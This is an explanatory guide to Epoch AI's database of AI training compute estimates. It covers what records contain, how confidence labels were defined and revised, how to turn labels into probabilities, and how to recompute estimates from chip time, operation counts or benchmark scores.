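# Epoch AI's compute estimates: confidence ratings, corrections and revision history

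## What Epoch AI estimates and what a record contains

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that collects data on artificial intelligence (AI). It maintains a public database of AI models, many of them listed with an estimate of training compute, the amount of computation used to train the model. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, the institute grew out of a group of volunteers who began gathering data on machine learning models in 2021. Stanford University's yearly AI Index draws on the database, and The Economist and Our World in Data have also used it.

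### Training compute and its unit

A developer trains a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of chips rather than the compute used in training runs.

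Researchers usually explain progress in AI by three inputs, which are compute, data and better algorithms. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, studied compute because it was the easiest of the three to quantify. Counting operations also allows comparison across decades. Chip-hours and spending are harder to compare, because a chip from 2024 does a very different amount of work in an hour than one from 2012, and chip prices change as well. The the trend in their data starts at about 3 × 10⁴ FLOP in 1952, and the largest models of early 2022 reach roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP.

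Epoch AI counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP and includes integer operations for some older systems, according to *Estimation*, the methods section of its documentation. It doesn't adjust for precision, so a 16-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one. Two models with the same figure may therefore have needed quite different amounts of chip time.

The training compute figure includes the training of any base model the developer built on, so adding the figures for two models with a shared base counts that base twice. Epoch AI's pages differ slightly on fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. *Records*, the guide to the database's fields, defines the training compute column as initial training plus fine-tuning, while *Estimation* puts fine-tuning in a separate column. If fine-tuning was a small part of the compute, the difference is too small to affect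 the rounded figure.

Epoch AI's training compute figures exclude failed runs and experiments. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the paper, explains that researchers rarely report computation that did not contribute directly to the final model. For a leading laboratory, the omission is large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A model's training compute figure is therefore a poor guide to how much computing a company did in a year.

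### Why outsiders estimate the figure

Epoch AI records a developer's own figure for training compute when the developer publishes one, but many do not. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness and found that training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, though part of that fall may come from changes to the indicators and the set of companies. AI21 Labs provides an example that does not depend on the scoring, since it disclosed a figure of 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 and no figure in 2025.

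*Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index, also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies that no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Outsiders can estimate training compute independently, as the chapter suggests, but only up to a point, because the undisclosed facts are the inputs they most want. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from a model's architecture and training data. If it can't, it multiplies chip time by chip speed and by the share of that speed that training runs typically achieve. If a developer publishes too little for either method, Epoch AI can still enter a rough figure inferred from the model's scores on standard tests, but the evidence for that figure is much weaker.

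### How the database grew and how models enter it

The database began as the dataset behind the 2022 paper, which covered 123 systems, compared with 15 in an earlier OpenAI analysis of the same question. Sevilla and colleagues warned that their collection was biased in several ways and "likely to contain mistakes". Epoch AI's *Inclusion* gives a total of 3,545 models on 13 June 2026, and a copy of the *Records* page from November 2026 gives 3,731. Other pages still give older totals, such as the "over two thousand" in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), so a count is of little use without its date.

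To qualify, a model must have reliable documentation, include a component that learns, and have actually been trained. An automated search looks for new releases every week, and staff add others that they find in papers, press releases and the news. Epoch AI aims to add major models within two weeks, but less prominent ones can take months. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and thin before 2010, with only 215 models from that earlier period in the June count.

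Epoch AI marks some models in the full list as notable, and 1,128 records give at least one reason for that status, such as wide use or a high training cost. The criteria vary between pages. *Inclusion* sets the citation threshold at 5,000, while the database's main page sets it at 1,000. *Records* defines "frontier" models as those in the top 5 by training compute at release, and the main page defines them as those in the top 10. A count of notable or frontier models can therefore depend on which definition was used.

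A model can be added to the database with very little data. The *Epoch Database Guide*, an older manual whose last listed edit was in February 2024, required the model's name and publication date but left training compute optional. A reviewer checked that the submitted values looked reasonable but did not have to repeat all the work behind them.

### Coverage, and what an empty cell means

The counts below come from the November 2026 copy of *Records* and refer to all 3,731 models.

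| Field | Content | Records with an entry | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Best available source on the model | 3,690 | 99% |
| Confidence | Label for the uncertainty of the values | 3,535 | 95% |
| Parameters | Number of learnable parameters | 2,377 | 64% |
| Notes fields | Evidence and arithmetic behind a value | 1,690 | 45% |
| Training compute estimation method | How Epoch AI obtained the figure | 1,449 | 39% |
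| Training compute | Point estimate in FLOP | 1,429 | 38% |
| Training hardware | Type of chip | 1,199 | 32% |
| Hardware quantity | Number of chips | 860 | 23% |
| Training time | Elapsed hours | 558 | 15% |
| Hardware utilization (MFU) | Share of peak speed that went into training the model | 63 | 2% |

Most records, 2,302 of them, have no compute figure. An empty cell means that Epoch AI has no estimate on record, not that the model was small or used no compute. Often the developer published too little to support an estimate.

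The confidence label can mislead when a record has no compute figure, which is true of at least 2,106 labeled records. A single label covers training compute, parameter count and dataset size, and it describes the most uncertain of those that have an entry. If the compute cell is empty, "Confident" therefore refers to the size of the model or of its dataset.

Epoch AI's interactive chart shows only models with values to plot, so a model missing from the chart may still be in the downloadable table. For a family of related models, Epoch AI favors the version that used the most compute, and a smaller version may have no record. If a record has no compute figure, a separate field may still give an idea of scale. It marks 521 models that Epoch AI thinks passed, or may have passed, 10²³ FLOP. Readers can also make a rough estimate themselves if the record lists parameters and dataset size.

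Empty cells also affect any average or trend in training compute, because it describes only the 1,429 models with figures, and the other 2,302 may differ. Stanford HAI similarly says that the recent part of its comparison of American and Chinese models cannot be fully substantiated, because the American developers have not directly reported their training compute.

### The parts of a record

Epoch AI illustrates the fields in a record with Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023. It is one of the better documented models of recent years.

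The point estimate is the number in the training compute column. The documentation shows it for this model as "8.1e+0", which would mean about eight operations. The exponent is evidently cut off, and 8.1 × 10²³ fits the rest of the record. The confidence label is "Confident", the narrowest of three bands for how far the true value may be from the recorded one.

The estimation method field reads "Hardware, Operation counting", so Epoch AI used both of its main methods. Users can also filter records by this field. Epoch AI advises those who study how compute relates to test scores to leave out estimates that it derived from test scores.

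The notes field shows the calculation as free text. For Llama 2-70B it has two calculations. One multiplies the 1,720,320 chip-hours that Meta reported by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilization of 40 percent, which gives 7.725 × 10²³ FLOP. The other uses a common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, and gives 8.4 × 10²³. Their average is 8.06 × 10²³, which rounds to the recorded value. Some records are less explicit. The documentation gives a single count, 1,690, for notes fields in general, so it is unclear how many of the 1,429 compute figures have their own note.

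The link leads to the source, preferably a paper or technical report, otherwise an announcement or news article. The link matters because the notes may quote only the one or two facts used in the calculation.

Other fields hold the inputs, and two of them are easy to misread. Training time excludes the training of a previously published base model, but the compute figure includes it, so multiplying chips by hours gives too low a result for a fine-tuned model. The utilization field for Llama 2-70B is 0.419, which equals 8.1 × 10²³ divided by the chips' peak output over the reported hours. This value appears to be derived from the compute estimate, so it cannot be used to check that estimate independently.

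### Estimates of chips and data centers

Epoch AI also estimates how much computing hardware exists and who has it. It expresses capacity in H100-equivalents, meaning the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines this number as a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations divided by that of the H100, multiplied by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Because this is theoretical capacity, converting it into FLOP would require knowing how long the chips ran and how well their operators used them.

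The main datasets on hardware are these:

- *AI Chip Sales* estimates the chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold or shipped. Most of its 90% intervals extend about 1.5-fold either way from the median.
- Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the stock among the companies that own it. Ownership differs from use: Google's chips serve its laboratory Google DeepMind, other parts of the company and outside cloud customers.
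- Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers the capacity available to five American developers, whether they own or rent it. For OpenAI in December 2025 the median is 1,743,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1,251,000 to 2,185,000.
- Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) follows the construction of large sites through satellite images, permits and public documents. At its launch the project covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, by the count in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

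Epoch AI also lists a dataset of more than 500 large computing clusters and a catalog of more than 170 types of AI chip.

### Revisions, corrections and new models

A total drawn from the model database can change for several reasons, only some of which reflect on the quality of the earlier figures. A revision is any change to a figure Epoch AI has already published. Many revisions imply no error. Under the 2024 guide, for example, a script updated citation counts every month, and the old counts had been correct at the time. A correction is a revision Epoch AI makes because the earlier figure was mistaken or better evidence has replaced it.

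When Epoch AI adds a model, existing records stay the same, but any total that includes the new model changes. Totals for past years can change too, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models. Filling in a missing compute estimate also raises the number of models with known compute, even though no published figure was wrong.

If a count of 2024 models above 10²³ FLOP is one higher than last month, Epoch AI may have found a model it had missed, estimated compute for a model that had no figure, or corrected a record from 8 × 10²² to 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Only the correction gives a reason to doubt last month's data, but the total alone doesn't show which change occurred.

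The AI Index's 2026 chapter, for example, uses a copy of Epoch AI's data from 12 February 2026 and counts 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones for 2025. The web edition of Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) gives 59 and 35 for the same year, without explaining the difference. According to a footnote in the full chapter, Epoch AI continually adds new and historic models, so yearly counts may differ between editions of the report. Later additions are therefore the most likely cause, but marking existing records as notable would have had the same effect. Confirming the cause would require comparing the two underlying copies of the data.

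## What a confidence label says about a compute figure

Epoch AI defines the three confidence labels as 90% intervals, ranges that should contain the true value nine times in ten. Each interval runs from the recorded value divided by a fixed factor to the recorded value multiplied by the same factor.

| Label | Factor in either direction | Orders of magnitude | 90% interval for a figure of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
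|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | about 0.5 | 1 × 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | 10 | 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | about 31 | about 1.5 | 9.5 × 10²³ to 9.5 × 10²⁶ |

In its documentation, Epoch AI writes the factors as ±3x, ±10x and ±31x, where ± means "multiply or divide by" rather than "plus or minus". The last factor is 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about 31.6. Half an order of magnitude would be 3.16, which Epoch AI rounds to 3. The top of a Confident interval is 9 times the bottom. The ratio is 100 for Likely and about 1,000 for Speculative.

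Epoch AI words this differently in the FAQ on the database's main page. There, Confident records are "accurate within a factor of 3x", Likely records within 10 and Speculative records within 30, with no mention of 90%. A September 2025 copy of the page has the same wording under the question "How accurate is the data?" Under the actual definition, one true value in ten may lie outside these factors, but someone who reads only the FAQ would take them for outer limits. If each interval had exactly a 90% chance of containing the true value, roughly 140 of the 1,429 compute figures in the November 2026 count would be off by more than their label's factor.

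Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation*, which covers the database's models trained on biological data, has the clearest wording. It describes the labels as "90% confidence that the recorded values are within the following bounds". The 90% is Epoch AI's own level of confidence, and only later disclosures by developers can test whether nine in ten true values fall within the bounds.

### One label for three values

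A record has a single confidence label, set by the most uncertain of its compute, parameter and dataset figures, so the label can make a compute figure seem less certain than it is. Suppose a developer publishes its training compute but describes its data only vaguely, and Epoch AI enters a rough guess for the dataset size. The record may then be labelled Speculative even though the compute figure came from the developer. But if a record is labelled Confident, Epoch AI considers any compute figure in it to be at least that certain.

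According to Epoch AI, compute is typically the most uncertain of the three values, so the label usually describes it. When Epoch AI estimates compute from parameters and training data, a tenfold uncertainty in the number of tokens also makes the compute estimate uncertain by a factor of ten. The label is more likely to mislead when the compute figure comes from the developer or from chip-hours, because neither depends on knowing the dataset size.

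The estimation method field can help spot such cases. If the method is "Reported" and the label is Likely or Speculative, the doubt probably concerns the parameters or the dataset, and the notes may confirm this. However, Epoch AI can enter several methods for one record, so the developer may not have published the whole figure even if "Reported" is listed.

Some entries in the confidence field have no interval at all. The biology documentation lists three further statuses:

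- Unknown means that Epoch AI has too little information for even a speculative estimate.
- Wrong means that Epoch AI knows the estimate is incorrect and has queued it for correction.
- Unverified means that nobody has yet assessed how certain the estimate is.

The field holds one value at a time, so a record marked Wrong no longer shows whether its figure was once Confident or Speculative. Some of the 3,535 records with an entry in this field may therefore have a label other than the three that come with an interval.

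### How the definitions changed

The labels are older than the intervals. In the *Epoch Database Guide*, Epoch AI defined them in words, mainly by how much its staff had to assume:

- Confident: the developers or other relevant sources reported all the inputs, and Epoch AI made no significant assumptions.
- Likely: Epoch AI had to assume something, such as the dataset size or the training duration, but had most of the key information and could easily compare the estimate with similar systems.
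- Speculative: the estimate rested on multiple assumptions that could be wrong.

According to the guide's edit history, Epoch AI updated the guide on 28 July 2023 to reflect this field's new "Wrong" status, for entries in which someone had noticed a mistake. On 4 October 2023 it renamed the field from "Epistemic status" to "Confidence". "Unverified" had a slightly different meaning then, marking new submissions that the database manager had not yet reviewed. Copies of the data from before October 2023 should have the older column name.

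According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI redefined the confidence field in terms of 90% intervals on 19 June 2024, when it launched the database on its "Data on AI" page.

The older, verbal definitions and the numerical ones can give the same record different labels. Under the verbal definitions, a single assumption about training duration could make an estimate Likely even if it could change the result by no more than a factor of two, which is Confident under the numerical definitions. An estimate with one assumption that could change the result twentyfold might also have counted as Likely under the verbal definitions, but it needs the Speculative interval under the numerical ones.

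It is unclear whether Epoch AI relabelled older records when it changed the definition in June 2024. The changelog entry covers only the definition, and neither the documentation nor the older guide addresses relabelling. For a record from before that date, the safest reading is that the label may reflect a count of assumptions, to which Epoch AI later attached an interval. If the database's "Last modified" field shows a date before 19 June 2024, the label predates the change, although someone may have reviewed it afterwards and left it alone. A later date is little evidence of when the label was assigned, because any edit to the record resets the field.

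Epoch AI has since changed the wording again. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which uses data retrieved on 26 November 2026, reproduces the intervals with Epoch AI's new description of each label. These descriptions concern the quality of the sources more than the number of assumptions. A Confident estimate uses specific technical details from a primary or reliable source, such as a paper in which a laboratory discloses that it trained a model on 30,000 H100 chips for 45 days. A Likely estimate uses a similar method but less reliable inputs, such as a detailed leak or an engineer's remarks on a podcast. A Speculative estimate is a best guess, perhaps based on the compute of other models with similar capabilities.

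The May 2026 copy of Epoch AI's *Estimation* page does not contain these descriptions, and one of its examples fits them poorly. The page uses GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as an example of a Speculative estimate because secondhand reporting allowed only a rough estimate of the training time and hardware. Under the newer descriptions, a detailed leak can be enough for Likely. An estimate based on such reporting could therefore get either label, depending on how detailed the leak was and which text the person entering the record followed.

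### From an interval to a probability

Users often need to know whether a model passed a compute threshold, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the European Union's AI Act. If a record lists 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times that threshold, how likely is it that the true value is below 10²⁵ FLOP?

The interval alone isn't enough to settle this, because Epoch AI does not specify how likely the different values inside it are. A convenient assumption, though not part of Epoch AI's definition, is that the error is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the true value follows a bell curve centered on the logarithm of the recorded figure. This suits an interval that extends by the same factor in both directions, because such an interval is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI sometimes works on that scale itself. For DNABERT, a model trained on DNA sequences, it had two estimates of 1.4 × 10²⁰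 and 8.11 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and recorded their geometric mean, which is the midpoint between them on a logarithmic scale.

The calculation then has four steps:

1. Take the base-10 logarithm of the label's factor. This is the distance from the center of the bell curve to either end of the 90% interval.
2. Divide by 1.645. A 90% interval leaves 5% in each tail, and on a bell curve the 5% point lies 1.645 standard deviations from the center. The result is the standard deviation of the logarithm.
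3. Find the distance from the estimate to the threshold. The estimate is three times the threshold, so the distance is log₁₀ 3, or 0.477, whatever the label.
4. Divide this distance by the standard deviation, and look up the share of a bell curve that lies further out than the result on one side.

| | Confident | Likely | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the label's factor | 0.477 | 1.000 | 1.500 |
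| Standard deviation (divide by 1.645) | 0.290 | 0.608 | 0.912 |
| Distance to the threshold | 0.477 | 0.477 | 0.477 |
| Distance in standard deviations | 1.645 | 0.785 | 0.523 |
| Chance that the true value is below 10²⁵ FLOP | 5% | 22% | 30% |

The first result, 5%, holds under any distribution with equal tails, because the threshold sits exactly at the lower end of the Confident interval. (If "Confident" meant exactly half an order of magnitude instead of a factor of 3, the result would be about 6%.) The other two results depend on the bell curve assumption. If all values inside the interval were equally likely on a logarithmic scale, with a 5% chance of falling outside it on each side, the chances would be about 29% for Likely and 36% for Speculative. None of these percentages is precise enough to quote to a decimal place.

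For other figures, the last step simplifies to 1.645 × log(estimate ÷ threshold) ÷ log(factor). Applying a spreadsheet's standard normal function to the negative of that number gives the chance that the true figure is below the threshold. When the estimate is close to the threshold, the label makes little difference to that chance. For an estimate of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the chance is 44% with the Confident interval, 47% with Likely and 48% with Speculative.

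Under the same assumption, the typical error is much smaller than the error at the ends of the interval. Half of all true values would lie within a factor of about 1.6 of a Confident figure, 2.6 of a Likely one and 4.1 of a Speculative one. Figures based on leaks may not follow this pattern, because a leaked figure can be nearly exact if the leak is genuine and far off if it is not.

A comparison of two records is subject to the errors in both. If two records are rated Confident, one lists twice as much compute as the other, and their errors are independent, the spread of the ratio is the square root of two times that of a single record. There is then a 23% chance that the model with the lower figure actually used more compute. For two Likely records, the chance is 36%. But the errors may not be independent. If Epoch AI assumed the same utilization for both models and it was too high for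 both, the error cancels out in the ratio, and the ranking is more reliable than these percentages suggest.

Adding up recorded figures tends to understate total compute. Each figure is in the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, but in plain FLOP the true value can be much further above it than below it. Under a lognormal assumption, the average of the possible true values is higher than the recorded figure by a factor of about 1.25 for Confident, 2.7 for Likely and 9 for Speculative. The factor of 9 comes largely from the extreme upper tail, where the lognormal assumption is least trustworthy, so it is a poor basis for adjusting a total. It is still a good reason to check how much of the total comes from Speculative records.

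### Other uncertainty scales

Epoch AI uses a different confidence scale in its list of models that it estimates were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. A version that refers to mid-2025 lists 33 models, with 9 labeled "High-precision", 14 "Low-precision" and 10 "Speculative". The accompanying text does not define these terms numerically.

The entries do not support reading the list's labels as new names for Confident, Likely and Speculative. GPT-4 is Low-precision in the list, and the database documentation uses it as an example of Speculative. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also Low-precision, with a figure of 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which Epoch AI inferred from Anthropic's comments that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI gives a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶, about a factor of three either side of the estimate. This is as wide as a Confident interval, although Epoch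 AI attaches no probability to the range.

"Speculative" also has a different meaning in this list. Eight of the ten Speculative models have no compute figure, so for them the label must describe Epoch AI's judgment that they passed the threshold. Epoch AI included one of these, OpenAI's video model Sora, because it outperformed a Meta video model trained with slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP and because OpenAI had more computing resources. Claude Opus 4 does have a figure, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the notes suggest a range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. A single factor can't express this range, because the low end is a third of the estimate and the high end is only about 1.3 times the estimate.

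Epoch AI names another 22 models that it believes are below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold but can't confidently rule out. Some have intervals that extend past the threshold, and others have no estimate but come from developers with large resources. The total of 33 is therefore a count of best guesses, which may include some models below the threshold and leave out some above it.

For chips, Epoch AI uses no labels and publishes an interval for each estimate where it can. The intervals appear in the table view of its chip sales data and when a user points at the chart. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* includes a row for Nvidia's A100 chip in the second quarter of 2022, with an estimate of 226,324 chips and bounds of 173,378 and 293,623. The bounds are within a factor of about 1.3 of the estimate, much narrower than a Confident interval. The row also gives a cost of $2,715,888,000,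 which is the number of chips times an assumed price of $12,000. The cost is written to ten digits but has no interval, because Epoch AI does not currently calculate intervals for total chip costs.

The same words have yet another meaning in Epoch AI's data on companies. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton et al., 2025) rates figures for revenue, funding, staff and usage as Confident, Likely or Uncertain according to their source. "Likely" means that the source is credible but secondary, such as a news report based on insiders. OpenAI's 2022 revenue of $28 million has this rating. The documentation does not apply the model database's factor of ten to such figures, which would give this one a range of $2.8 million to $280 million.

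The model database may contain more exact information than the label. DataHub's *All AI Models*, a republished copy of the database, has columns for a lower and an upper bound on training compute, separate from the confidence column. Epoch AI's field guide does not include these columns, and DataHub's field list does not show how many records have bounds or what probability the bounds represent. If a downloaded record has bounds, they are worth checking before the general interval, since Epoch AI may have chosen them for that specific model.

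### Charts and tables without the label

Epoch AI's interactive chart puts a small question mark on Speculative models to warn users against treating the figures as very precise. Epoch AI may have had only partial information about the hardware, a leak, or scores on standard tests to work from, or the developer may have given only vague details, such as "months" of training or "trillions" of data points.

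Confident and Likely models have no such mark, so two plain dots can differ greatly in reliability. The 90% interval of a Likely figure spans two orders of magnitude, which can be enough to move a dot past many of its neighbors on a chart of recent models.

Other publishers may leave out the warning altogether. The current Our World in Data chart colors models by whether the developer reported the compute or Epoch AI estimated it, which is useful but does not replace the confidence label. Llama 2-70B, whose compute Epoch AI calculated from published hardware and training details, has a Confident label, while a figure guessed from a model's test scores may be uncertain by a factor of 31. Both count as estimated, so their dots are the same color. The text below the chart defines the labels. The older Our World in Data chart, *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems,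 by domain* (2025), gives even less information about confidence. Its subtitle describes the figures as estimates from AI literature, "albeit with some uncertainty".

In the threshold example, a reader who sees only "3 × 10²⁵ FLOP" can't tell whether the chance that the true value is below the threshold is 5% or 30%. Anyone who copies a figure into a table can avoid this by including the label and the interval, for example "3 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Likely, 90% interval 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁶)". The table should also give the date the figure was copied, since both the figure and the label can change.

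Epoch AI's own summaries can also omit uncertainty. *Announcing Epoch's dashboard of key trends and figures* promised confidence intervals and labels for how uncertain each result was. The November 2026 text of the dashboard, *Trends in AI* (2026), gives the growth of training compute for leading language models as 5× per year, with neither an interval nor a label, but a summary of Epoch AI's main findings gives the same rate with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. This interval describes a trend across many models, so it is much narrower than the interval for any one record, but it widens quickly when someone projects the trend forward. Over five years, growth of 4× a year multiplies compute by about 1,000, and growth of 6× a year multiplies it by nearly 7,800.

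## Recomputing an estimate from its record

Users can recompute many of the database's estimates with a calculator, because the notes field often contains the inputs and the formula. Repeating the arithmetic catches errors such as a wrong unit. It also shows which input affects the result most and is therefore most important to check against the source.

If a developer reports its training compute, Epoch AI enters that figure. Otherwise it uses one of three methods, listed here in order of preference.

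| Method | Formula | Input most likely to be wrong | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting operations | 6 × parameters × training tokens | Number of tokens, if the developer did not publish it | Same factor as the error in the tokens |
| Hardware | Chips × time × peak speed × utilization | Utilization, or the chips and time themselves if they come from leaks | About 1.3-fold for utilization in the usual range, fourfold or more for leaked inputs |
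| Benchmark scores | Read off a curve fitted to other models | The assumption that the model turns compute into scores as efficiently as those models | 2.2-fold on average, sometimes about fivefold |

### Counting operations

The formula in the table applies to dense language models, which use all their parameters for every token. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The forward pass, which runs the model on the token, takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four. If the developer trained for several epochs, or full passes through the data, the result has to be multiplied by the number of epochs, unless the token count already includes the repeats.

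Epoch AI prefers this method because a hardware estimate usually requires a guess about utilization. Counting is still approximate, as Epoch AI's worked example shows. The example uses the model from *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Adding up the operations layer by layer gives 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token for a forward pass. The developers trained the model for 300,000 steps with batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens, so the total is 3 × 3.1 × 10⁸ × 7.5 × 10⁹, or about 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

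The short formula, with the 213 million parameters reported in the paper, gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, 37% more. Most of the gap comes from about 62 million parameters in the embedding tables, which turn words into lists of numbers. The model only looks these values up, so they add parameters but almost no arithmetic. Embedding tables usually make up a much smaller share of a large model, so the short formula works better for large models.

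The token count is usually the least certain input. A developer that reports only "trillions" of tokens may mean 2 trillion or 15 trillion, which changes the compute estimate by a factor of 7.5.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, and the formula should use only those active parameters. The database's parameter column also includes the inactive ones. For a model with 400 billion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any one token, using the total would give an estimate eight times the correct one.

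### Chip time and peak speed

The hardware formula needs the training time in seconds and the peak speed in FLOP/s. Epoch AI demonstrates it with ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020. OpenAI wrote that training one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. The calculation is 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

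Two of those inputs, the utilization of 0.3 and the number format, are assumptions. A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, which OpenAI did not specify. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers because a large company trained the model in 2020. The database has a separate field for number format, but Epoch AI fills it with the help of a language model that made errors on 4% of a test set of 192 models, so it is worth checking the source before relying on that field.

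For large training runs, Epoch AI gives a typical utilization of 30 to 50 percent. If the true value lies in this range, an assumption of 40 percent is off by a factor of 1.33 at most. But the true value may be lower. In an analysis of research spending and training compute, Epoch AI assumed only 15 to 35 percent for pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. It assumed 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Reinforcement learning requires the model to generate a lot of text, which chips do less efficiently than training on it.

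If an estimate assumes 40 percent utilization but the run reached only 15 percent, the compute figure is 2.7 times too high. For a reinforcement learning run at 5 percent, it is eight times too high. This error hardly affected the total when reinforcement learning made up a small share of training, but a single utilization value for the whole run is harder to justify for newer models.

The error can also be large when the chip count and training time are not public. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI used ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips and 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the low ends gives 3.6 million chip-days, and multiplying the high ends gives 16.5 million, which is 4.6 times as many. This spread does not include uncertainty about utilization.

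Sometimes only the cost of training is known. Epoch AI estimated the compute of Mistral Large, a French language model, from its reported training cost and a cloud company's price for chip time. Dividing the cost by the price per chip-hour gives the total chip-hours without needing the chip count and duration, but the price is uncertain too. For GPT-4.5, the analysis that gives the chip range also uses a price range of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour, which adds another factor of two to the uncertainty.

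### Llama 2-70B both ways

The notes for Llama 2-70B, as described earlier, contain one calculation for each method. In Epoch AI's text, the hardware calculation is 311.84 TFLOP/s × 1,720,320 hours × 0.40. A TFLOP/s is 10¹² FLOP/s, and the written formula leaves out the conversion from hours to seconds. With it, the steps are:

1. 1,720,320 hours × 3,600 = 6.193 × 10⁹ chip-seconds.
2. 6.193 × 10⁹ × 311.84 × 10¹² = 1.931 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the chips could have done in that time.
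3. 1.931 × 10²⁴ × 0.40 = 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

Counting operations gives 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The online version of the notes shows this without the multiplication signs, as "670B2T", which is unintelligible to readers who don't already know the formula.

The two results differ by 9%. They would agree exactly at a utilization of 43.5 percent, which is well inside the usual range.

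Both the arithmetic and the geometric mean of the two results round to the recorded 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI says it prefers counting operations, which would have given 8.4 × 10²³. The difference is too small to matter here, but it shows that records do not always follow the stated order of preference.

As another check, multiplying the 1,000 chips by the 1,728 hours listed in the hardware fields gives 1,728,000 chip-hours, within half a percent of the figure in the notes. The notes also quote Meta's total of 3.3 million GPU-hours, which covers the whole Llama 2 family. Using that total for the 70-billion-parameter model alone would almost double the estimate.

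### How the inputs decide the label

Epoch AI bases the confidence label on which inputs are uncertain and by how much. If the developer reported everything, or if the estimate needs no assumptions, the label is Confident. An assumed utilization doesn't change this, because the usual range of 30 to 50 percent is much narrower than the factor of three that Confident allows. For Llama 2-70B, utilization of 30 percent would give 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP and 50 percent 9.7 × 10²³, both within a factor of 1.4 of the recorded value.

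MedBERT, a model for medical records, falls into the Likely category. Its developers trained it for a week on one V100 chip but did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's tensor cores, the circuits that speed up the main calculations. These choices could change the compute by a factor of four. With the fast 16-bit setting and 40 percent utilization, a week on one V100 comes to about 3.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and dividing by four gives 7.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

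A fourfold difference between the two values can still fit a Confident rating. If Epoch AI entered their midpoint on a logarithmic scale, each value would be only a factor of two away from it. The Likely rating makes more sense if the recorded figure is near one end of the range. Users who recompute such a record should check the notes to see which setting the figure is based on.

The documentation uses GPT-4 as its example of the Speculative rating, because the inputs to the estimate come from secondhand reports. Epoch AI's figure is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, gives another outside estimate of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining alone, only 19% higher. This agreement is limited evidence that the figures are accurate, because outsiders who estimate GPT-4's compute may be working from the same leaks. If a leaked chip count is wrong, every estimate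 based on it will be wrong in the same direction.

### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When a developer releases a model without useful details about its size, data or hardware, Epoch AI can estimate its training compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. Epoch AI first collects scores for models with known training compute. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve that relates the score to the logarithm of compute. It then uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the new model's score. The final estimate is the median of the results from all available benchmarks.

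The median matters because an S-shaped curve is nearly flat at both ends. If a model gets almost every question right, one more correct answer can correspond to a very large change in compute.

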